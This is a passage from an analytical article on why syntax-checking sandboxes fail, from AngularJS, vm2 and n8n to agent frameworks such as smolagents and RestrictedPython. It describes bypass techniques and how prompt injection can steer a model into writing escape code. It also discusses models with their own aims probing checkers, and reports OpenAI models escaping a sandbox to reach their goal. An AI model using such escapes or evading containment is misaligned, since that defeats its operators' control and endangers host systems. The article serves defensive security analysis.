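This is a good argument for the design, but an implementation can still have flaws. If guest and host share an engine, one overlooked object can be enough for a complete escape. Caja's developers (2013) reported such an oversight in a newer mode that relied on freezing. The freezing step missed some built-in objects, and a guest that got hold of one might have been able to make trusted code run the guest's code outside the sandbox. The older mode, which rewrote programs, did not have this flaw. Freezing also has to cover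 every object that a new edition of the language adds, so a sandbox of this type becomes less safe when its developers stop working on it, as Caja's did.

Figma therefore had to consider more than the repairs. It called the separate engine "intrinsically more secure" because the engine ruled out all confusion between objects inside the sandbox and objects outside it, including undiscovered cases. But Figma kept the option of returning to Realms as the technology matured.

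A separate engine also doesn't solve the problem that object capabilities address, because a useful guest still needs some functions from the host. The loading function described in Caja's 2016 advisory would have been just as dangerous if the host had given it to a guest in QuickJS. In the advisory's case, the host's own function carried out the guest's request, so the guest didn't need to confuse any objects.

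## Have sandboxes of recent years failed for the same reasons?

JavaScript sandboxes built after FBJS and ADsafe have mostly failed for the same reasons, and most of the holes that researchers found in them closely resemble holes in the older ones. AngularJS, Google's framework for interactive web pages, checked small expressions in the browser until 2016. vm2, a library for Node.js, wraps the objects that pass between guest and host. n8n, which companies use to automate office work and connect AI models to their data, filtered expressions by their syntax in nearly the same way as FBJS.

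### AngularJS

AngularJS evaluates expressions between double braces in a page, so `{{1 + 1}}` appears as 2. The page's developers write these expressions, but many websites also insert visitors' text, such as search terms, into their pages. AngularJS evaluated any double-brace expressions in that text too, so visitors could supply guest code. PortSwigger's *XSS without HTML* shows that this happened even when the site had neutralised all the HTML in the text.

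AngularJS parsed each expression, rewrote it as a JavaScript function and inserted calls to its own checks. One check raised an error if a value was `window`, a page element, or the constructor `Function` or `Object`. Another rejected property names such as `__proto__`. AngularJS also turned names that would have referred to global variables into properties of an object it supplied. The expression language was much smaller than the languages of the older sandboxes, and guest code could not define functions.

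Gareth Heyes of PortSwigger found that a guest didn't need to define a function, because it could replace one existing function with another. AngularJS's parser read the expression one character at a time with `charAt`, a method that all strings inherit from a shared prototype. A guest could replace `charAt` with a different built-in function that returned longer text. The parser checked whether this text was a letter by testing whether it fell between "a" and "z". JavaScript compares strings from the first character, so the longer text passed. The parser then accepted a whole piece of code as a variable name and copied it into the function it was building.

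FBJS guests had replaced Facebook's `ref`. Here the guest replaced something the checker used but its developers hadn't thought of as part of the checker. SES prevents this attack by freezing the built-in objects before any guest runs.

Google patched the flaw in AngularJS 1.5.0, in January 2016. PortSwigger lists 14 sandbox escapes, including this one, for successive ranges of versions from 1.0.1 to 1.5.11. Four used an object as a property name and controlled its conversion to text, as Maffeis and Taly had done to defeat FBJS's `idx`. The last changed an expression's syntax tree while AngularJS was still compiling the expression.

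The AngularJS team patched these escapes, but Google's *AngularJS expression sandbox bypass* explains that the company didn't count them as vulnerabilities, because it had never offered the sandbox as a security feature. Developers used it as one anyway, which AngularJS gives as the reason for removing it in version 1.6, released in December 2016. According to the AngularJS security guide, the sandbox had made attacks harder but had never prevented them. PortSwigger's entry for version 1.6 and later is the same short expression that had worked in 1.0.1, so the removal gave up whatever protection three or four years of patches had added. But it also made clear to website owners that they had to keep visitors' text out of their templates.

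### vm2 and the objects that cross the boundary

Node.js's built-in `vm` module runs code with a separate global object but in the same engine and process. Its documentation warns that it is not a security mechanism. If the host passes in even an empty object, guest code can follow its prototype chain to the host's own built-ins. vm2 tries to close this gap with *proxies*, which stand in for other objects and intercept every operation on them. When a guest reads a property through a proxy, vm2 returns the result in another proxy. Together, these wrappers are called a *membrane*.

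This design needs no list of forbidden property names, and guests can write nearly anything the language allows. vm2 analyses a program's syntax tree only if the program contains `catch`, `import` or `async`. Instead, the membrane has to wrap every host object on every route into the sandbox. *Sanddriller* (AlHamdan and Staicu, 2023) studied 15 known escapes from vm2 and traced all of them to a host object that had arrived unwrapped. In one case, vm2 let guests use part of Node's `process` object. When a guest made one of that object's methods fail, Node threw a host error object, and the guest caught it without a proxy around it.

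vm2 had about 3.5 million downloads a week in October 2022. In July 2023, after two more escapes, its owner Patrik Simek ended the project. Vonblankenburg (2023), in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*, quotes the main contributor, who used the name XmiliaH, on the cause. Node itself intercepted some of the guest's calls, and their arguments therefore never got a proxy. vm2 could not repair this without giving up the `vm` module on which it was built. Vonblankenburg concluded that the approach might simply have reached a dead end.

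Simek released version 3.10.0 on 24 October 2025 under the heading "Resurrection". heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2* says he had given up because Node had become too complex, and found no explanation of why he had resumed. The next critical flaw appeared in January 2026. It concerned promises, which are objects that stand for a result not yet available. A program attaches functions to a promise, and the engine calls them when the result arrives or the operation fails. vm2 filtered what these functions received from one kind of promise, but the other kind had been overlooked.

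In May, The Hacker News (2026) credited six researchers with finding another 11 flaws in vm2, five of which XmiliaH had reported. In its *VM2 Node.js Library security advisory (AV26-432)* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security urged users to update. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* now lists 45 advisories for 2026, compared with four for 2023. That count omits an escape through WebAssembly, which GitLab records separately in *CVE-2026-26956* (2026).

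The 45 are not all escapes. Some let a guest exceed its time or memory limit, and others work only if the host has allowed a risky module. The number also reflects how many people were looking, and AlHamdan and Staicu suspected that vm2's earlier record was partly due to its popularity. The causes say more than the total:

- **Denylists of modules.** vm2 kept a list of Node modules that no guest should load, and the list omitted `child_process`, which starts other programs. A host that forbade `fs`, the module for reading and writing files, still left guests `fs/promises`, which does the same.
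- **Features newer than the defence.** The 2022 edition of JavaScript let an error carry another value as its `cause`. vm2 cleaned other nested errors but not this one, so a host object could come in with it. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-47210* (2026), the new feature was a way for WebAssembly code to wait for a promise.
- **Partial repairs.** At least six of the advisories describe a way around an earlier fix. After vm2 removed the WebAssembly functions behind CVE-2026-47210, somebody found another WebAssembly function that broke the same rule.
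- **A filter in front of the checker.** To save time, vm2 skipped its syntax analysis if a program contained none of the three words above. Such a program could then use an internal variable that held vm2's own security functions.

Allowlists had flaws too. OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass in the NodeVM external-module resolver* (late September 2026) describes how vm2 checked only whether a module's path began with a permitted path. Permission for a module in the folder `foo` therefore also covered a neighbouring folder called `foo2`, whose code ran in the host.

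The vm2 documentation warns that "new bypasses will likely be discovered in the future" and that vm2 should not be anyone's only defence. It describes vm2 as suitable for code from relatively trusted authors when the host needs to interact closely with the guest. For completely untrusted code, it recommends a separate engine heap, a separate process or a container.

### SandDriller

AlHamdan and Staicu wanted to find such leaks automatically. They had noticed that many known exploits consisted of rather innocent-looking code, and guessed that ordinary test programs might stumble on new ones. Their tool, SandDriller, took 46,606 small programs that engine developers use to test JavaScript itself, 41,034 from the language's official conformance suite and 5,572 from V8, the engine in Chrome and Node. It then worked as follows:

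1. It added a check at each point where a new object might enter the sandbox: after a function call, in a `catch` block, and at the start of a function.
2. While the program ran, the check followed all the properties that led on from the new object and looked at where the prototype chains ended. If a chain ended in an `Object.prototype` other than the sandbox's own, the object probably came from the host.
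3. The program then tried to write a property through the suspicious object.
4. After the run, the host looked for that property on its own built-ins. If it was there, the guest had escaped.

The tool also made up to five variants of each program, in which a function threw another function for a `catch` block to call. Nine of the 27 exploits the researchers had collected followed that pattern. In a little over 17 hours, SandDriller made more than three billion checks on six sandboxes and three versions of Node. More than 115,000 runs violated a sandbox's rules:

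| Sandbox | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| ADsafe | 45,287 |
| near-membrane, from Salesforce | 39,570 |
| safe-eval | 35,536 |
| Realms shim | 115 |
| vm2 | 82 |
| SES | 0 |

These figures are a poor measure of how many flaws each sandbox had, because one flaw can make thousands of programs fail. When AlHamdan and Staicu sorted the results by hand, they found 13 distinct problems. ADsafe's figure is especially unfair to Crockford's design because recent versions of JSLint no longer enforce ADsafe's rules. The test therefore ran the library without its checker, and guest programs could escape by using `this`.

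SES did best, but it also had the most programs stop with an error or time out, partly because it doesn't let guest code change built-in objects. Testing can't show that a sandbox has no holes. The import escape from SES became public in the same year as the SandDriller paper.

One discovery explained trouble in several sandboxes. When a guest program read an error's `stack` property, which lists the functions that were running, Node's C++ code could create new errors with the host's prototypes. These errors appeared inside the guest program, so they never crossed the boundary where a membrane could have wrapped them. AlHamdan and Staicu reported this to the Node developers, who replied that the fault lay with the sandboxes, since `vm` promised no security. Three of the exploits also worked on SandTrap, a research sandbox that other people had independently built on `vm`.

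Michiel Borkent ran into the older problem of computed property names in SCI, his interpreter for programs written in Clojure rather than JavaScript. SCI gives these programs only selected functions. One of the functions reads array elements, but on a JavaScript host it will read any property of any value, including `constructor`. In *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe*, Borkent advises against relying on SCI as a sandbox on such hosts.

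### n8n's layers

An n8n workflow is a chain of steps. It might read a web form, ask a language model to summarise the answers and post the summary in a chat. In almost any field of a step, the user can write an expression, a piece of JavaScript between double braces that might, for example, convert an email address to lowercase. The n8n server that runs these expressions also stores the passwords and keys of every service the workflows use, so it has to protect those credentials from anyone allowed to edit a workflow.

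Nehorai (2026), in *Achieving Remote Code Execution on n8n Via Sandbox Escape*, and Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, describe the defences as they stood at the turn of the year:

1. n8n gave the expression a reduced set of global objects, with `Object`, `Array` and `Math` but without `eval`, `Function` or `require`.
2. A text search rejected any expression in which the word `constructor` followed a dot.
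3. A parser turned the expression into a syntax tree. One check rewrote functions so that `this` referred to a harmless substitute. Another rejected property names on a denylist, including `__proto__`, `prototype` and `constructor`.
4. Where the program computed a name, n8n inserted a run-time check.
5. n8n turned the tree back into text and ran it with the `Function` constructor.

In the fourth step, a property access changed like this:

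```
obj[key]        // becomes  obj[this.__sanitize(key)]
```

FBJS had wrapped computed names in `idx` in the same way. Cohen calls n8n's sandbox "genuinely well-designed", and by the standards of FBJS it was, since guest code had to get past all five of its layers. But the layers were built on shared assumptions about what dangerous code looks like.

### Five breaks in nine months

CVE-2025-68613, which n8n disclosed in December 2025, had the same flaw as the cat example in the first section. When an expression called an ordinary function without an object in front of its name, `this` was Node's real global object. n8n responded by rewriting `this`, as described in step 3.

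On 21 December, Cohen and a colleague at Pillar Security found that the checks in step 3 didn't recognise some common syntax. JavaScript has several ways to write the same property access:

```
book.title              // checked
book["title"]           // checked
book[`title`]           // not checked
```

The backticks in the last line mark a *template literal*, a string into which a program can insert values. A parser gives it a different node type from an ordinary string, and the checker looked only for the ordinary type. The checker also missed one form of function. It rewrote `this` in functions that began with the word `function`, but not in *arrow functions*, a shorter form that takes its `this` from the surrounding code. An expression could combine these two gaps with a forbidden name that belongs to V8's error reports to run any command on the server. This became CVE-2026-25049,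 which Cohen scores at 10 out of 10.

Template literals and arrow functions have been part of JavaScript since 2015, and most programmers use them every day, so a changing language is not to blame here. JSLint had made a similar mistake when it accepted forbidden names in quotation marks inside an object literal.

n8n released a patch on 23 December that covered template literals, and the next day the researchers got past it. A program can also set a property by calling a function:

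```
Object.defineProperty(book, "title", { value: "Persuasion" });
```

The syntax tree for this line contains a call with three arguments, one of which is the string "title". The checker examined the names in property accesses but ignored strings in arguments. ADsafe's `getStyle` had likewise accepted a property name from guest code without checking it. According to Cohen, the first patch dealt with one notation but not the underlying mistake, which was to assume that all code accessing a property is written as a property access. The two companies worked on a broader fix, which n8n released in version 2.4.0 in January.

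Later that month, Nehorai, a researcher at the security company JFrog, published CVE-2026-1470, in which the checker and the engine disagreed about what a name meant. The cause was the `with` statement:

```
function f() {
    var title = "a decoy";
    with (book) { return title; }       // "Emma"
}
```

A checker that sees `var title` may treat `title` in the next line as this local variable, but the engine looks in `book` first and finds the property there. n8n checked names that the program hadn't declared, but a declaration like the one above made it treat a forbidden name as a harmless variable. The text search from step 2 missed the name because it had no dot in front of it.

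Js, Caja and strict mode had all excluded `with` years earlier. Nehorai suspects that n8n's developers overlooked it because everyone advises against it. An allowlist of syntax would have excluded `with` even if nobody had thought of it. Nehorai's team also broke n8n's separate sandbox for Python.

In July, NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* (2026) recorded another bypass that let an expression run code on the server. The entry does not describe how the bypass works, but it locates the flaw in n8n's handler for computed property names, which corresponds to `idx`.

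The fifth break, CVE-2026-86076, most resembles 2008. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-86076* explains that the function that checked computed names was an ordinary property that programs could overwrite. An expression could define a class with a field of the same name, which replaced n8n's function with the guest's. The guest's function returned every name unchanged, so `constructor` passed. In a repair similar to Facebook's, n8n made the property unchangeable and added its name to the words that a class may not use.

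All five attacks required an account with permission to edit workflows. The n8n team acknowledged Cohen's first report within hours and fixed all five. The team was capable and did not neglect the problem, but after repairing its filter quickly, it still had to repair it again within weeks or months.

### The move to isolates

n8n has since stopped relying on the filter on its servers. According to n8n's *Expression engine*, from version 2.35.0 the server by default runs expressions in an *isolate*, a separate instance of V8 with its own heap that shares no objects with the host program. Administrators can choose QuickJS instead, the engine that Figma adopted. The old engine is still available under the name `legacy`, but n8n advises against it and plans to deprecate it.

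The isolate engine had its own flaw while it was still optional. GitLab's *GHSA-hx4h-vr3m-45vh* (July 2026) reports that an expression could misuse array element access to get a reference to one of the host's built-in objects, then change that object's prototype and bring the server down. Since the two heaps share no objects, the reference presumably came through the functions that n8n gives expressions for reading a workflow's data.

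AlHamdan and Staicu had found a worse leak of this sort in 2021 in isolated-vm, a library that lets Node programs use V8's isolates. If the host shared any function with a guest, the guest could use the function's `constructor` to run code in the host. The n8n flaw led only to a denial of service, according to GitLab, whereas the breaks of the old filter gave attackers control of the whole server.

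While a user builds a workflow in the editor, n8n also evaluates expressions in the user's browser to show a preview. There it still uses the `legacy` engine by default, although version 2.41.0 introduced QuickJS as an alternative and n8n strongly recommends it. CVE-2026-86076 allowed an expression saved by one user to run code in the session of any colleague who opened the workflow. n8n has fixed that flaw, but a new flaw in the filter would expose colleagues in the same way.

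### Old causes and new ones

The clearest difference is how fast the language and its engines now change. The third edition of JavaScript dated from 1999, and the designers of ADsafe and FBJS could treat it as fixed. None of the breaks that Maffeis, Taly and their contemporaries reported depended on a new feature. The language now gets a new edition every year, Node adds modules and functions of its own, and several vm2 escapes work only on the most recent versions of Node.

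| Recent cause | Recent examples | Counterpart of 2008 to 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| The guest replaced a function that the checks used | AngularJS's `charAt`; n8n, CVE-2026-86076 | FBJS's `ref` and `idx` |
| The guest controlled how an object turned into a property name | Four AngularJS escapes | FBJS's `idx`; the same flaw with style values in ADsafe |
| `this` gave the guest the global object | n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | Methods in Facebook's libraries; `right` on people.com |
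| The checker missed another notation for the same thing | n8n, CVE-2026-25049 | JSLint and quoted names in object literals |
| A trusted function accepted a forbidden name as an argument | The bypass of n8n's December patch | ADsafe's `getStyle` |
| The checker and the engine resolved a name differently | n8n, CVE-2026-1470 | FBJS's scope objects |
| A denylist was incomplete | vm2's list of modules | ADsafe's list, on pages that had added methods |
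| A host object reached the guest unwrapped | vm2; n8n's isolate engine | An ADsafe function that exposed page elements |
| A repair left a related route open | n8n's December patch; at least six vm2 advisories | Facebook's first repair, which left scope objects within reach |
| The language or engine gained a feature after the defence was designed | vm2, with `cause` and WebAssembly | **New** as a cause of actual breaks |
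| The engine created host objects inside the guest's program | vm2 and SandTrap, with Node's error reports | **New** |
| An allowlist compared only the beginning of a module's path | vm2, CVE-2026-100721 | **New** |

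## Where is model-written code vetted by its syntax today?

An *agent* is software that lets a language model act, for example by searching the web or editing a file, through functions called *tools*. Some agents let the model write a whole program for each action, so their developers face the same problem that Facebook and Yahoo! had with outside applications. A few have chosen a similar approach. smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, runs the model's programs in a restricted interpreter by default, and PraisonAI, another framework for building agents, scans them for forbidden names. These programs are in Python, but many of the holes in such systems resemble those in FBJS.

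### Why a model would write programs

More commonly, the model writes only the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, in a data format called JSON, and the host makes the call. To add up three ticket prices, the model then has to request each price and do the sum itself. One short program can do all of it:

```
total = 0
for city in ["Paris", "Rome", "Oslo"]:
    total += ticket_price(city)
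print(total)
```

The host provides the `ticket_price` tool, and the rest is ordinary Python. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* argues that code lets a model combine actions, reuse functions and keep a result such as an image in a variable, and that models have seen plenty of good code in training.

But if the host passes the program to Python's standard interpreter, the program can also delete files or send data elsewhere, with all the rights of the user who started the agent. Hugging Face lists four ways a harmful program might arise. The model may make a mistake, or someone may have tampered with it. The model may also follow instructions in a web page, which is known as *prompt injection*, or a stranger may misuse an agent that is open to the public. In the last two cases, the attacker has to get the model to write the program.

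### smolagents' interpreter

ADsafe and FBJS passed an approved or rewritten program to the browser's own engine. smolagents' local executor instead parses the program into a syntax tree and executes the tree's operations itself. If Hugging Face's developers haven't defined an operation, the program stops with an error. This is an allowlist of syntax, so a new Python construct causes an error until somebody adds support for it.

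The executor also restricts imports. In version 1.13.0, a program could load 11 standard modules, including `math`, `random` and `datetime`, and the developer had to authorise any others. The executor stopped a `while` loop after a million iterations. More recent versions have a default time limit of 30 seconds, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*.

All this controls the operations, but the values they work on are still ordinary Python objects, which can hold references to other objects. Hugging Face gives the example of `random`, a module for generating random numbers, which holds a private reference to `os`, a module that can run system commands. Allowing `random` would also have given access to `os` if the executor had not blocked that route separately. Hugging Face later added a run-time check of every value that an operation returns. It allows numbers, strings and lists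 but blocks dangerous functions and modules. This is better than checking the name that led to the value, but somebody still has to know which functions are dangerous.

Researchers got past these checks several times:

- In version 1.14.0, guest code could use approved modules and functions to run anything on the host, despite what NVD's *CVE-2025-5120 Detail* describes as both static and dynamic checks. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* gives 1.17.0 as the repaired version.
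- OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) attributes a second escape to incomplete checks on "dunder" attributes, whose names begin and end with two underscores. Many of them lead into Python's internals, much as `__proto__` and `constructor` do in JavaScript. An attacker needed prompt injection to make the agent write the program. Hugging Face fixed this in version 1.21.0.
- In March 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail* recorded that the second repair was incomplete. The person who found the flaw had contacted Hugging Face and received no answer, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* listed no fixed version.

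NVD's *CVE-2026-2654 Detail* describes another 2026 flaw, a *server-side request forgery* through Python's `requests` library, in which an attacker makes the host contact an address they choose. The library was not among the 11 default modules, so a developer would have had to authorise it. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from the security company NCC Group, advises against adding such imports. It recommends that a model's throwaway programs do only logic, arithmetic, text handling and tool calls, and that developers write a separate, constrained tool for each outside service.

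Hugging Face's description of the executor has become more modest. In what appears to be an early version of its guide, it called the executor "designed for security", though not watertight. By version 1.13.0 it was calling the executor "a first layer of security" and adding that no local Python sandbox could really be watertight. In the current reference, it says the executor "is not a security sandbox". This may also explain why nobody answered the report in 2026. If the executor isn't a sandbox, a way around it need not count as a vulnerability, which is the position Google had taken on AngularJS.

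### RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython is older than FBJS. It began as part of Zope, a website-building system that let users write small Python scripts through the web. The Zope Foundation's *RestrictedPython* lists releases back to 2004, so it wasn't designed for language models, but a developer can use it in the same way to vet a model's program.

In their documentation, the makers of RestrictedPython say that it defines a safe subset of Python. The tool checks the program's syntax tree and replaces sensitive operations with calls to *guards*, functions through which the host applies its own policy:

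```
book.title          # becomes  _getattr_(book, "title")
book["title"]       # becomes  _getitem_(book, "title")
```

RestrictedPython uses the same division of labour as FBJS, with `_getattr_` in place of `idx`. It also has the same weak point, because guest code could replace the guard by defining its own `_getattr_`. To prevent this, RestrictedPython rejects variable and parameter names that begin with an underscore.

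Until June 2026 it overlooked one kind of parameter. Python lets a programmer put a slash in a function's list of parameters:

```
def label(amount, currency, /):
    return f"{amount} {currency}"
```

Callers must supply the parameters before the slash by position, so `label(5, "euros")` works but `label(amount=5, currency="euros")` doesn't. Python gained this notation in 2019. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) explains that RestrictedPython checked the names of every kind of parameter except these. A guest could give one of them a guard's name, and each rewritten access inside that function then called whatever the guest had supplied instead of the guard. Facebook's `ref` had failed in nearly the same way in 2008. The harm an attacker could do depended on the host application, and in some applications the flaw could have led to full control. RestrictedPython fixed it in version 8.3.

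RestrictedPython's release notes are unusually candid about how hard it is to follow a changing language:

| Python version | What RestrictedPython's developers did | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | Read its list of changes in 2021 and found nothing that required action | In September 2024 they fixed a leak through a feature new in 3.10 |
| 3.11 | Allowed `except*`, a new way to handle several errors at once, in 2022 | In January 2025 they banned it because it could allow an escape |
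| 3.15 | Allowed it in May 2026, with a warning that nobody had done a security audit | |

RestrictedPython banned `except*` because a bug in the standard Python interpreter made it treat one type of object as another, which a guest could use to get past RestrictedPython. The checker's rules correctly matched what the construct was supposed to do. In GitLab's *CVE-2025-22153* (2025), the maintainers say that the bug should be fixed in Python itself and that they would remove the feature until then. No proof about the language could have revealed this flaw, because the interpreter did not follow the language's rules.

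RestrictedPython has a better record than vm2. GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, a public list of known flaws, has only six entries since 2023, though the tool may also have attracted fewer attackers. Its makers state on the documentation's front page that RestrictedPython is "not a sandbox system or a secured environment". But the same sentence adds that it helps to define a trusted environment and run untrusted code inside it, which a developer could easily read as a promise of safety.

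### An error message that carried an object

At least three of the six entries involve *string formatting*, a convenience for putting values into text:

```
"{0.title} has {0.pages} pages".format(book)    # "Emma has 474 pages"
```

Here `{0.title}` makes Python look up the attribute `title` on the first value. A checker that reads the syntax tree finds a string and a call to `format`, but no attribute access. The attribute name is inside the string, which a program can assemble while it runs, and Python's own code performs the lookup. A tool like RestrictedPython therefore has no operation to replace with a guard. In December 2025, n8n's checker similarly ignored a property name that a program passed to a JavaScript function as a string.

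For a long time formatting had one reassuring limit, which was that it produced only text. A guest might use it to read a password, but it couldn't call a function whose description it had printed. Python 3.10 removed this limit in October 2021. When a program asks for an attribute that doesn't exist, Python raises an error, and since that version the error has carried the object on which the lookup failed:

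```
try:
    book.colour
except AttributeError as problem:
    problem.obj         # the book itself
```

The feature helps Python suggest the right spelling of a mistyped name, but it also applies to lookups inside format strings. If one of those lookups failed partway, the guest could catch the error and take from it a real object that its own code was not allowed to reach.

This caused CVE-2026-0863, a flaw in n8n's Code node, a workflow step in which users write longer programs in JavaScript or Python. Nehorai describes a strict filter that converted each Python program to a syntax tree and checked every node. It allowed no imports by default and blocked 22 built-in functions, including `getattr`, which reads an attribute whose name the program supplies as text, much like square brackets in JavaScript. Formatting and the new error together let a program read attributes this way without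 `getattr`, and no node in the syntax tree showed it. Nehorai's team could then run any command.

Nehorai calls sensitivity to changes in the language a fundamental weakness of sandboxes that work on syntax trees. That explains how the hole arose, but n8n had added this Python runner recently, years after Python 3.10 came out, and its new filter still fitted the older language. NVD's *CVE-2024-47532 Detail* had publicly described RestrictedPython's leak through the same error attribute in September 2024, and GCVE (2026) dates the publication of n8n's flaw to 18 January 2026.

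Other Python tools had trouble with formatting too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026) records an escape through format strings from asteval, a restricted interpreter that isn't an agent product. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61774 · Pypi · Praisonaiagents* (2026) reports that PraisonAI's validator looked for forbidden names only in the program's constants. It missed names that a program put together at run time, just as a search for "title" misses `book["ti" + "tle"]`, and the program could then use formatting to read the forbidden attributes. RestrictedPython had to repair formatting again in September 2026, because the class `string.Formatter`, if a host had made it available, did its own lookups without going through the guards.

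These failures can occur in any language where programs can look things up by names they compute and where trusted library code will do the lookup for them. They don't depend on JavaScript's prototype chain or its peculiar `this`.

### Running ordinary code in isolation

According to Hugging Face's guide, the only way to run model-written code securely is to isolate it from the local environment. A smolagents developer can replace the local executor with one that sends the program elsewhere, and Hugging Face's *smolagents 1.25.0* lists five options. Docker runs programs in *containers*, which have their own files and processes but share the core of the host's operating system. E2B, Modal and Blaxel are remote services. The fifth option combines Pyodide, a version of Python compiled to WebAssembly, with the JavaScript runtime Deno. Speed is less of an objection than it used to be, since Blaxel's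 virtual machines resume from hibernation in under 25 milliseconds.

With these options the model can write ordinary Python, including any attribute or built-in function, because the limits apply to the environment. Hugging Face's Docker example gives the container 512 MB of memory, half a processor core and at most 100 processes, and runs the code as a user with almost no rights. The code can still do damage inside the container, but it has to break out to reach the host's files.

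n8n's Python flaw shows how much this matters, because n8n can run the same filter in two settings. In *internal* mode, the guest's program runs in a separate process on the n8n server itself. NVD's *CVE-2026-0863 Detail* warns that the flaw could then lead to a takeover of the whole installation. In *external* mode the program runs in a container beside the server, and Nehorai notes that an attacker would have needed another exploit to get out of it. A later flaw in the filter had a similarly uneven effect. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, it could compromise the entire host in internal mode, whereas in external mode the attacker might reach other tasks. So the container did not protect guests that shared it from one another.

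Isolation also fails if the host mishandles data the guest returns. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists a flaw in smolagents' remote executor, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* scores at 10 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for the dunder escape. The flaw involved *pickle*, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads it. If a host loads pickled data from a hostile guest, the guest's code runs on the host, however good the container is. smolagents now accepts only JSON unless the developer allows it to fall back to pickle.

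It is also difficult to keep secrets from generated code. In the simpler of two set-ups for E2B, smolagents sends the agent's state and the generated programs to the sandbox but keeps the developer's keys outside. According to Hugging Face's guide for version 1.13.0, this did not work for an agent that directs other agents, because the agents in the sandbox had no key to call their models. The guide's solution was to run everything in the sandbox and pass the key in. A hostile program could then read and use the key without accessing the host.

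### What the check is for

A check that serves as the *security boundary* has to be sound in the sense defined earlier. As an *early filter* in front of a container, the same check doesn't have to catch everything, because the container still limits the damage. It may stop some attacks and quickly give the model an error message to learn from. A *guard against accidents* has the least demanding requirement of the three. It only has to catch programs that nobody designed to get past it, such as one with an endless loop, so ordinary testing can show how well it works.

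Hugging Face's evidence supports the last of these uses. The company reports that it tried its interpreter on a variety of tasks without ever seeing damage. That is good reason to expect few accidents, but little reason to trust the interpreter with a program that an attacker has influenced. Accidents can still happen, too. Hugging Face points out that if a developer authorises Pillow, an image-editing library, a program can fill the disk with thousands of images without breaking any rule.

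The makers' own documents assign the checks to these uses roughly as follows:

| Product and setting | What its makers claim | Use of the check |
|---|---|---|
| smolagents, local executor | Restricts imports and built-ins, but is not a security sandbox | Guard against accidents |
| RestrictedPython | Helps to run untrusted code in an environment the host defines; the host should take other precautions too | Part of a security boundary |
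| n8n's Python node, internal mode | Unsuitable for production or for sensitive data | Security boundary in practice |
| n8n's Python node, external mode | The separate task runner provides the isolation | Early filter |

A product's default setting can undermine a careful disclaimer. In smolagents 1.13.0, an agent ran its programs in the local executor unless the developer chose another. For anyone who kept that default and let the agent read web pages, the interpreter was the security boundary. n8n's *Task runners* also gives internal mode as the default, although n8n has deprecated that mode and will remove it in a future version.

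n8n's advice is not consistent either. In n8n's *Set up task runners*, the company warns that in internal mode anyone who can edit a workflow could potentially read the database, the encryption key and the stored credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* notes that organisations often grant this permission to legitimate users. Yet n8n's *Harden task runners* tells administrators that Code node executions "are secure", and presents the separate container as a way to harden them further.

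## What changes when the author of the program is a capable model?

The value of a syntax check depends on who or what is trying to get a program past it. The designers of the 2008 JavaScript sandboxes worried about hostile people. A program written by a language model can do harm because the model made a mistake, because an attacker planted text that steered the model, or because the model itself pursues something its users don't want. The program's text may be identical in all three cases, so a checker that reads only the text would give the same result. But passing the check is much better evidence of safety when the risk is a mistake than when it is an attacker or the model's own aims.

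### Three kinds of author

Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder of invoices, and the model mistakenly writes a program that also deletes the parent folder. Nobody chose this program for its ability to pass the checker, so it very probably deletes files in the usual notation, and a checker that forbids that notation will stop it. Developers can estimate how often such accidents will get through by collecting programs that the same model wrote for similar tasks and counting the harmful ones that the checker accepts. They have to repeat the exercise when they change the model or the tasks. The check catches only mistakes that need a forbidden operation, so it would accept a program that uses only permitted operations but gives a wrong total because it adds ticket prices in three different currencies without converting them.

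When an attacker steers the model through a planted web page or email, the attacker is in effect the author. *vm2 Sandbox Escape Vulnerabilities*, by the security company Kodem, cites Microsoft researchers as saying that if prompts can influence the code an agent runs, a sandbox escape turns a prompt injection into control of the host. The attacker can install a public library such as smolagents or RestrictedPython at home and try programs until one passes. The victim's records will show only one program, accepted on the first attempt. The New York Times trusted an advertiser who posed as Vonage, and an agent's user may similarly trust the model without knowing whose page it has just read. The model may protect the user by refusing to write the planted program or by garbling it, but this doesn't show whether the checker works.

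A model with aims of its own has more opportunities than an outside attacker because it may write programs for the host all day and see the checker's verdicts as part of its normal work. Its aims need not be hostile, since a model that training has made very persistent may treat a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July 2026 new OpenAI models apparently did whatever it took to achieve their goal.

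| Author | Who looks for holes in the checker | What a checker could establish | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that errs | Nobody | Few accidents of the forbidden kinds get through | Tests on programs from the same model and similar tasks |
| A model steered by an attacker | The attacker, possibly in advance on a private copy | No accepted program can do certain things, whoever wrote it | An argument that the checker is sound for this host |
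| A model with unwanted aims | Possibly the model, during ordinary work | The same | The same, plus a review of what the permitted operations can do |

The last row needs more because such a model may be able to do harm without a hole in the sandbox. If the host lets programs send email, a program can email a confidential file to the wrong person using only permitted calls. A model steered by an attacker outside the company can do this too, but the attacker may not know which files and tools the agent has.

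### What a low miss rate measures

A checker *misses* when it accepts a program that harms the host. Its miss rate, the share of harmful programs it accepts, depends on which harmful programs somebody tried.

Ordinary use gives almost no information about how often a checker misses harmful programs. Hugging Face never saw damage from its interpreter, but a checker that accepted everything would have had the same record if none of the programs was harmful. A better test uses programs that are known to be harmful. If a checker rejects all 3,000 programs in such a test, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, because a checker with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would reject all 3,000 only about 5% of the time. This holds only for programs drawn in the same way as the test programs.

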